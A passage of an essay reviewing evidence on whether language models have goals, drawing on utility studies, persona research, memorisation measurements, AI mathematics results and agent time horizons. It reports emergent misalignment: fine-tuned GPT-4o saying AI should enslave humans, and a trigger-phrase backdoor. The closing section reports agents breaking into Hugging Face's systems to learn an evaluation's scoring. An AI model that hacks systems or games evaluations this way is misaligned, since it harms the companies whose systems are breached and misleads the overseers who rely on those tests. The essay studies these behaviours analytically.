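In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in stories and games, so the model seems to have followed a habit learned from text even when it hindered the task.

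Arghal and colleagues read the model's internal numbers and recovered a rough map of its position and the goal's, along with some of its planned moves. The model's actions mostly agreed with this map. So a goal in the prompt can shape what the model represents and does, though other familiar cues can lead it away from that goal.

### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

A system with stable goals should also rank outcomes consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

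They then looked for a single set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a difference into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better this formula predicted choices the researchers had held back. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

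Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of the held-back choices on average. The models' choices are therefore consistent, at least for questions in this form.

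### What happens when the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about lives in the same 11 countries but let it answer "no preference", which it did for every pair. When they removed that option, the unequal preferences returned. They conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask.

That may go too far. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model asked directly may deny valuing some nationalities more than others, and developers have good reason to train it to give that answer. The model could have a real bias and be trained to answer "no preference", or it could have no preference and choose arbitrarily when forced to. Neither set of answers shows what the model would do if lives depended on its choice.

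The order of the options also matters. Because Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, a model that always answers "A" is scored as indifferent, even though it has ignored the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options. When the question included no time horizon, 92 to 98 per cent of choices in a subset of the tests stayed the same when the order changed, but order mattered much more at some horizons. For the Claude models, the effect was largest at 20 to 50 years. In opinion surveys, Khan and colleagues found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

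Mazeika and colleagues checked their own rankings in similar ways. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. An average over many forced choices is evidently much steadier than a single survey answer. But the researchers did not offer the models a neutral answer in any of these checks.

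Even a stable ranking would not show that a model has goals. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would predict its choices without error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that coherence alone is uninformative, and that a rational agent need not have a preference between every pair of outcomes. Most people would also rank a fall in poverty above a kayak, so a good summary of human writing would contain much of the same ranking. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that larger models have similar utilities because they train on overlapping data.

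The rankings would be better evidence of goals if they predicted what models do when something depends on it, but so far they predict this poorly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested its rankings in behavioural experiments and found that outcomes a model ranked highly did not reliably work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites another study in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them. Consistency also depends on what researchers ask for. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge numerically how much a person would value various flights, flats and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. However, those judgments concerned someone else's preferences rather than the models' own.

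### The character account

The character account offers a different explanation for goals that appear in the text but are hard to attribute to the model. People write with beliefs and aims, so anything that predicts their writing well has to keep track of those aims. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a language model infers from a prompt what sort of author probably wrote it, and that this inference shapes the continuation much as an author's intentions would. The model can do this for many authors without sharing any of their aims.

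In the same year, a writer using the name janus published *Simulators*, an essay that compares a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how everything in a world moves, including its people, but they have no goals. The essay calls the model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, applied the idea to chatbots. They used the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot that says it has thought of one may not have chosen anything. If the user regenerates its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. They conclude that the model maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation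 goes on.

Anthropic's researchers have since looked for character traits inside networks. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) prompted models to display a trait, such as malice or flattery, and then its opposite. They used the average difference between the network's internal numbers in the two cases as a direction for the trait. Adding that direction to the internal numbers made the model display the trait, and when fine-tuning changed a trait, the model's internal numbers had usually shifted along that trait's direction. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) draws on this work to describe post-training as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that a network learns to produce in pretraining. The essay leaves open whether the network also has goals beyond those of the Assistant.

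This account makes two distinctive predictions. The first is that apparent preferences should change with cues about who is speaking, even though the parameters stay the same. Khan and colleagues saw this when they had models rate job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a careers coach. They chose roles that should not affect the judgment, but the ratings changed significantly on three of the six cultural traits they tested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise argues that the deployment setting changes a model's preferences. A software log left GPT-4o's ranking intact, but a log gives little reason to think that someone new is speaking.

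The other prediction is that traits should change together. If training makes one behaviour more likely, other behaviours typical of the same kind of person should become more likely too, even on unrelated subjects. By contrast, a store of associations should change its responses mainly to prompts that resemble the new data, and a system with settled goals should keep them while it learns a new skill.

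### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers.

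On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, so the 20 per cent figure partly reflects the choice of questions. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent in the most affected cases.

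The controls are what make the experiment informative:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause.
- Another model learned from the same kind of insecure code, but the user now asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. It did not become misaligned either.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests complied more often than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. The effect is therefore not just a loss of safety training.
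- When the training examples contained insecure code only if the prompt included a certain trigger phrase, the model misbehaved only when the phrase appeared.

The character account explains this pattern most naturally. Someone who puts a security flaw in a beginner's program without saying so is probably malicious, or at least doesn't care about the beginner. Fine-tuning on such examples makes a character like this more likely, and the character also has opinions on other subjects. A teacher who supplies flawed code for a security class is not malicious, so fine-tuning on the same code in that context doesn't make a malicious character more likely.

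A defender of the knowledge-store account could say that insecure code and hostile remarks occur near each other in the training text, for example on hacking forums, so raising the probability of one raises the other. The security-class control makes this harder to maintain, because the code was still insecure but the model did not become hostile. The defender would have to say that the model associates hostility with the whole situation, including what the user asked for and what the assistant did not disclose, which amounts to describing a character.

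After fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered most questions normally and stated malicious intentions in some of its other answers. A mixture of characters, one of which appears about a fifth of the time, fits those answers better than the claim that fine-tuning made the model a single agent with a new goal of doing harm. An agent with that goal would be expected to pursue it steadily and would have reason to hide it.

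The character account can explain almost any behaviour after the fact, because one can usually imagine somebody who would behave that way. Evidence from inside the network constrains it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning. In ordinary text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, which is easier to explain if the earlier fine-tuning had switched characters than if it had rebuilt the model's values.

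The characters can still do harm, because one that wants to deceive the user can write a deceptive message whether or not the network behind it wants anything. If post-training made one character appear in almost every conversation, the character account and the goal claim would predict nearly the same behaviour. Their predictions would differ only for unusual prompts and further training.

### Whether predicting text is a goal

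Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models lack a goal, which he considers the most important part of intelligence. He said that predicting the next token is not a goal about the world, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. In his view, a model learns what a person would say rather than learning, as an agent does, what happens when it acts.

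The measure that MacDermott and colleagues devised supports his view of pretraining. They prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect. During pretraining, the network's predictions do not affect the next token, which is already fixed in the document.

Training with rewards changes this, because what the model writes affects the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. Patel replied similarly, citing models trained to solve math problems. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is quite different from learning how the physical world behaves, which requires experience.

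His answer is weaker for a coding agent, whose programs fail in ways that nobody can deduce from assumptions alone. But the argument from rewards is also weaker than it seems, because developers use rewards to select behaviour, and the selected network need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. It may have learned habits that happened to earn rewards, like the model that kept collecting a useless key. Sutton also wants an agent to keep learning from experience, but most deployed models have fixed parameters, and once a conversation ends they keep only what the harness has saved.

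## What is observed when models are used

If language models are stores, their everyday output should repeat a good deal of existing text, and researchers have measured how much it does. Other evidence from use, such as claimed discoveries and long tasks, is less controlled. In those cases it is often hard to tell whether the model retrieved an answer or worked it out.

### How much ordinary output repeats existing text

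Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots 3,696 harmless writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a tutorial. They searched ten terabytes of web text for every stretch of at least 50 characters (about eight words) that also appeared in the responses. These stretches made up between 7 per cent (Google's Gemini models) and 15 per cent (Claude 3 Opus) of the response text. Rates were similar in two collections of real conversations.

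Some of these matches are clichés, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two writers could easily produce independently. But the typical human answer to the same story and explanation prompts contained no matches. Models also repeated nearly twice as much text in news articles about events before their training ended as in articles about later events, so memorisation contributes to the overlap.

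The rate depended heavily on the task. It was over 27 per cent for encyclopaedia articles, while half of the short stories had no matches. Long copies were rare. About 2.5 per cent of responses contained a matching stretch of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000 characters. People produced the most extreme cases, because some reviewers on the film site IMDb had copied older reviews.

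Aerni and colleagues had to use web text as a substitute for the models' training data, which the developers keep secret. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, avoided this problem by testing three base models whose full training text is public. They counted outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from that text. Such matches appeared in 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of outputs when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and in 9 to 13.6 per cent when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, they appeared in 41.4 per cent of the outputs of one model, OLMo 3 32B, and most of the matches the researchers inspected were code and coding exercises. Post-training may raise or lower these rates.

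*StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by five newer chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with paired human stories. It found near-verbatim overlap in only 0.07 to 0.32 per cent of cases, but this check would miss copying from any other story.

A model that can recite a novel when given the opening words rarely recites at length in ordinary use. The searches behind this finding would miss paraphrases, though.

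### Discoveries that were already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, and Weil deleted his post (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had done a useful literature search, which one would want from a good knowledge store.

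The same mistake happened again that Christmas, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved another Erdős problem, but within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open and reported four new solutions and nine earlier ones that had been forgotten.

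Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problem sound easier than it was. Shalizi's account of prompting as conditioning explains this well, since a text that introduces a famous open problem rarely contains a solution. But people also give up sooner on problems they think are hopeless.

Retrieval explains later results less well. In early January, Barreto and Price had a solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

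### What announcements leave out

Most of the impressive results come from companies that sell the models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the gaps in this evidence, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often do not disclose the cost or how much mathematicians guided the model. When OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model in August 2026, one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many (eWeek, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). Ten solutions from twenty attempts would be evidence of a much more dependable ability than ten from two thousand.

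Outsiders also do not know what the models trained on. Tao describes a spectrum of results, where at one end the training text contains the complete solution and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model combines known results and techniques, as mathematicians also do. Nobody retrains a large commercial model without the relevant papers to find out where a result falls, so field observation has no control group. Field observation can show that a system produced a result, but usually not which ability produced it.

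### A test on 68 open problems

Epoch AI's test avoids several of these gaps. Bloom chose 68 important and difficult Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one without human guidance in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied software brought Astra's total to 5, at a cost of over $220,000.

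One of the five problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the example, n is 4 and 2ⁿ is 16, so the largest number, 8, is half of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that for any fraction, however small, there is such a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

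No proof of any of these conjectures was known when Epoch built the test, so Astra could not have retrieved a complete one. Its arguments also seemed to vary across repeated attempts. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six disproofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of another also contained three. A model reproducing a stored proof would be more likely to give the same one each time.

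The proofs are strong evidence that models can reason, even if they turn out to combine familiar ideas. They are weaker evidence about how often models can do such work. The low score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean adds its own difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

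By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Later models may train on these solutions, so Epoch can compare those models fairly only on problems still unsolved when their training data ended.

### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching a database of genes for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed that the DNA beside the gene for one such enzyme repeated in a pattern somewhat like that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*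 reports that the company had neither determined what the system does nor published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The group had not yet published its findings, but had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he had uploaded drafts of his thesis, and his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found on its own.

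According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's October article *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. No independent source has confirmed Anthropic's statement about its training data either.

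The overlap alone does not show that Claude retrieved the finding. Two groups that search the same data for oddities may well notice the same one. If Claude had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts, it might be able to describe the pattern without access to the database. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model it trained before Mestre uploaded the drafts. A success would support Anthropic's account, although a failure might only mean the older model was less capable.

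### How long a task models can complete

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizons*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 73 per cent of two-hour tasks and 27 per cent of eight-hour tasks. These are hours of human work, and the model may take much more or less time.

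METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4 (2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 (2025) at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the latest estimate in the range METR considers reliable. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

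A long horizon is hard to explain if models lose track after a few steps. But the horizon is measured in human working time, and some tasks take people hours because they first have to read documentation that a model has already learned in training. The horizon therefore reflects stored knowledge as well as reasoning. It also gives little support to the claim about goals, because METR supplies the goal of each task.

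### What the weights and the harness contribute

On long tasks, the harness does part of the work, such as tracking the task's state and starting the next step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model and the harness together.

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by keeping one fixed and changing the other. Epoch ran all five models in the same harness and only Astra solved anything, so that difference came from the models. ARC Prize kept the model fixed and changed the harness in tests on its interactive games. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in a standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the prompt.

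The harness does not always matter much. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, on another collection of open mathematical conjectures, adding helper agents, a lasting memory and a library of mathematics papers did not improve accuracy over a simple agent with few tools. This may be because a player of an unfamiliar game has to remember what it has tried, whereas a proof may depend more on finding the right idea.

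*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) supports this reading. It claims that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable reproduced one of Astra's results in ordinary chat windows. But OpenAI had already announced the result, so the people who asked knew an answer existed, and the chatbots might have found it on the Web.

### Agent systems as compressors

Delétang and colleagues measured language models by how well they compress text. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose measuring whole agent systems the same way. The sender and receiver share a model and its tools, and the sender transmits only what the receiver's system still needs to reconstruct the target. The value of a component, such as a search tool, is the average number of bits it saves:

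value = average message length without the component − average length with it.

If many answers would be acceptable, the sender does not have to specify one exactly. It can try the system with different random seeds and send the number of one that produces an acceptable answer. The receiver then runs the system with that seed. Identifying one of 32 seeds takes 5 bits. If none of them works, the sender encodes the exact target with arithmetic coding instead.

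| Target | Component | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chess move | A list of legal moves | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| The answer to a question | The relevant documents | 24.5 | 6.2 |
| The answer to a question | Misleading documents | 24.5 | 21.5 |
| A protein of a given family | Feedback from a checking program | 403.0 | 27.6 |

The list of legal moves saves 3.3 bits, so it makes the actual move about ten times as probable on average. The measure can also detect progress that barely changes the success rate. Raising the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ saves 90 bits, though the system would still almost always fail.

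These experiments were small, with 100 chess games and 100 proteins, for example. The protein result is also less dramatic than it looks. A usable seed takes about 6 bits, including one to identify the sender's method, while a failure takes more than a thousand. Nearly all the reduction in bits therefore comes from the rise in the success rate from 68 to 98 per cent.

This extends the compression view to agents. Like a language model's loss, it measures how much a component helps but doesn't show whether the component retrieves or reasons.

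### A small model that looks facts up

If knowledge and reasoning are separate, developers might be able to keep a model's reasoning and remove most of its knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, proposed this in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general methods for solving problems, and that the knowledge may hold the model back by leading it to rely on memory. He would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

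Allen-Zhu and Li measured a limit of 2 bits per parameter, at which a billion parameters could hold at most 250 megabytes of facts. Qin and Zhang's results suggest that search can supply many of the facts that don't fit. With the relevant documents in the prompt, the answer to a question took about a quarter as many bits, and adding misleading documents raised the number only from 6.2 to 7.3. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues suggests that recitation can be partly separated from reasoning, since it removed most recitation and left performance on logic puzzles almost unchanged, though it damaged arithmetic.

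Small models hold fewer facts than large ones, but they have often reasoned worse too, so size does not cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. In tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, adding two steps to school mathematics problems lowered the score of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 far more than that of GPT-4o. Those models date from 2024 and differ in training as well as size, so better training might narrow the gap.

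A search tool helps only if the model searches for the right thing. The unit distance result depended on connecting a question about points on a plane with algebraic number theory. A model trained without any algebraic number theory would have been unlikely to search for it. It should be possible to move facts such as birthdays and capital cities out of the parameters, but much harder to move the knowledge needed to recognize which facts are relevant to a problem.

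### An explanation by motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in an August report that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation was scored.

A defender of the knowledge-store account could say that the training text contains many stories of people who break into systems or game a test, and that the agents continued such a story. This might explain why each step was available to them. But to predict which information the agents would look for next, the defender would have to specify that the story is about someone trying to find out how the scoring works. The explanation would then include the motive again and assign it to a character, as the character account does.

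The explanation therefore depends on the motive, but the incident does not show that the motive belongs to the model. It could have come from the task, from a habit that earlier rewards had strengthened, or from messages between the agents. The incident also had no comparison group. A controlled test could repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation and tell some of the agents in advance exactly how the scoring works. If METR's explanation is right, the informed agents should have much less reason to attack.
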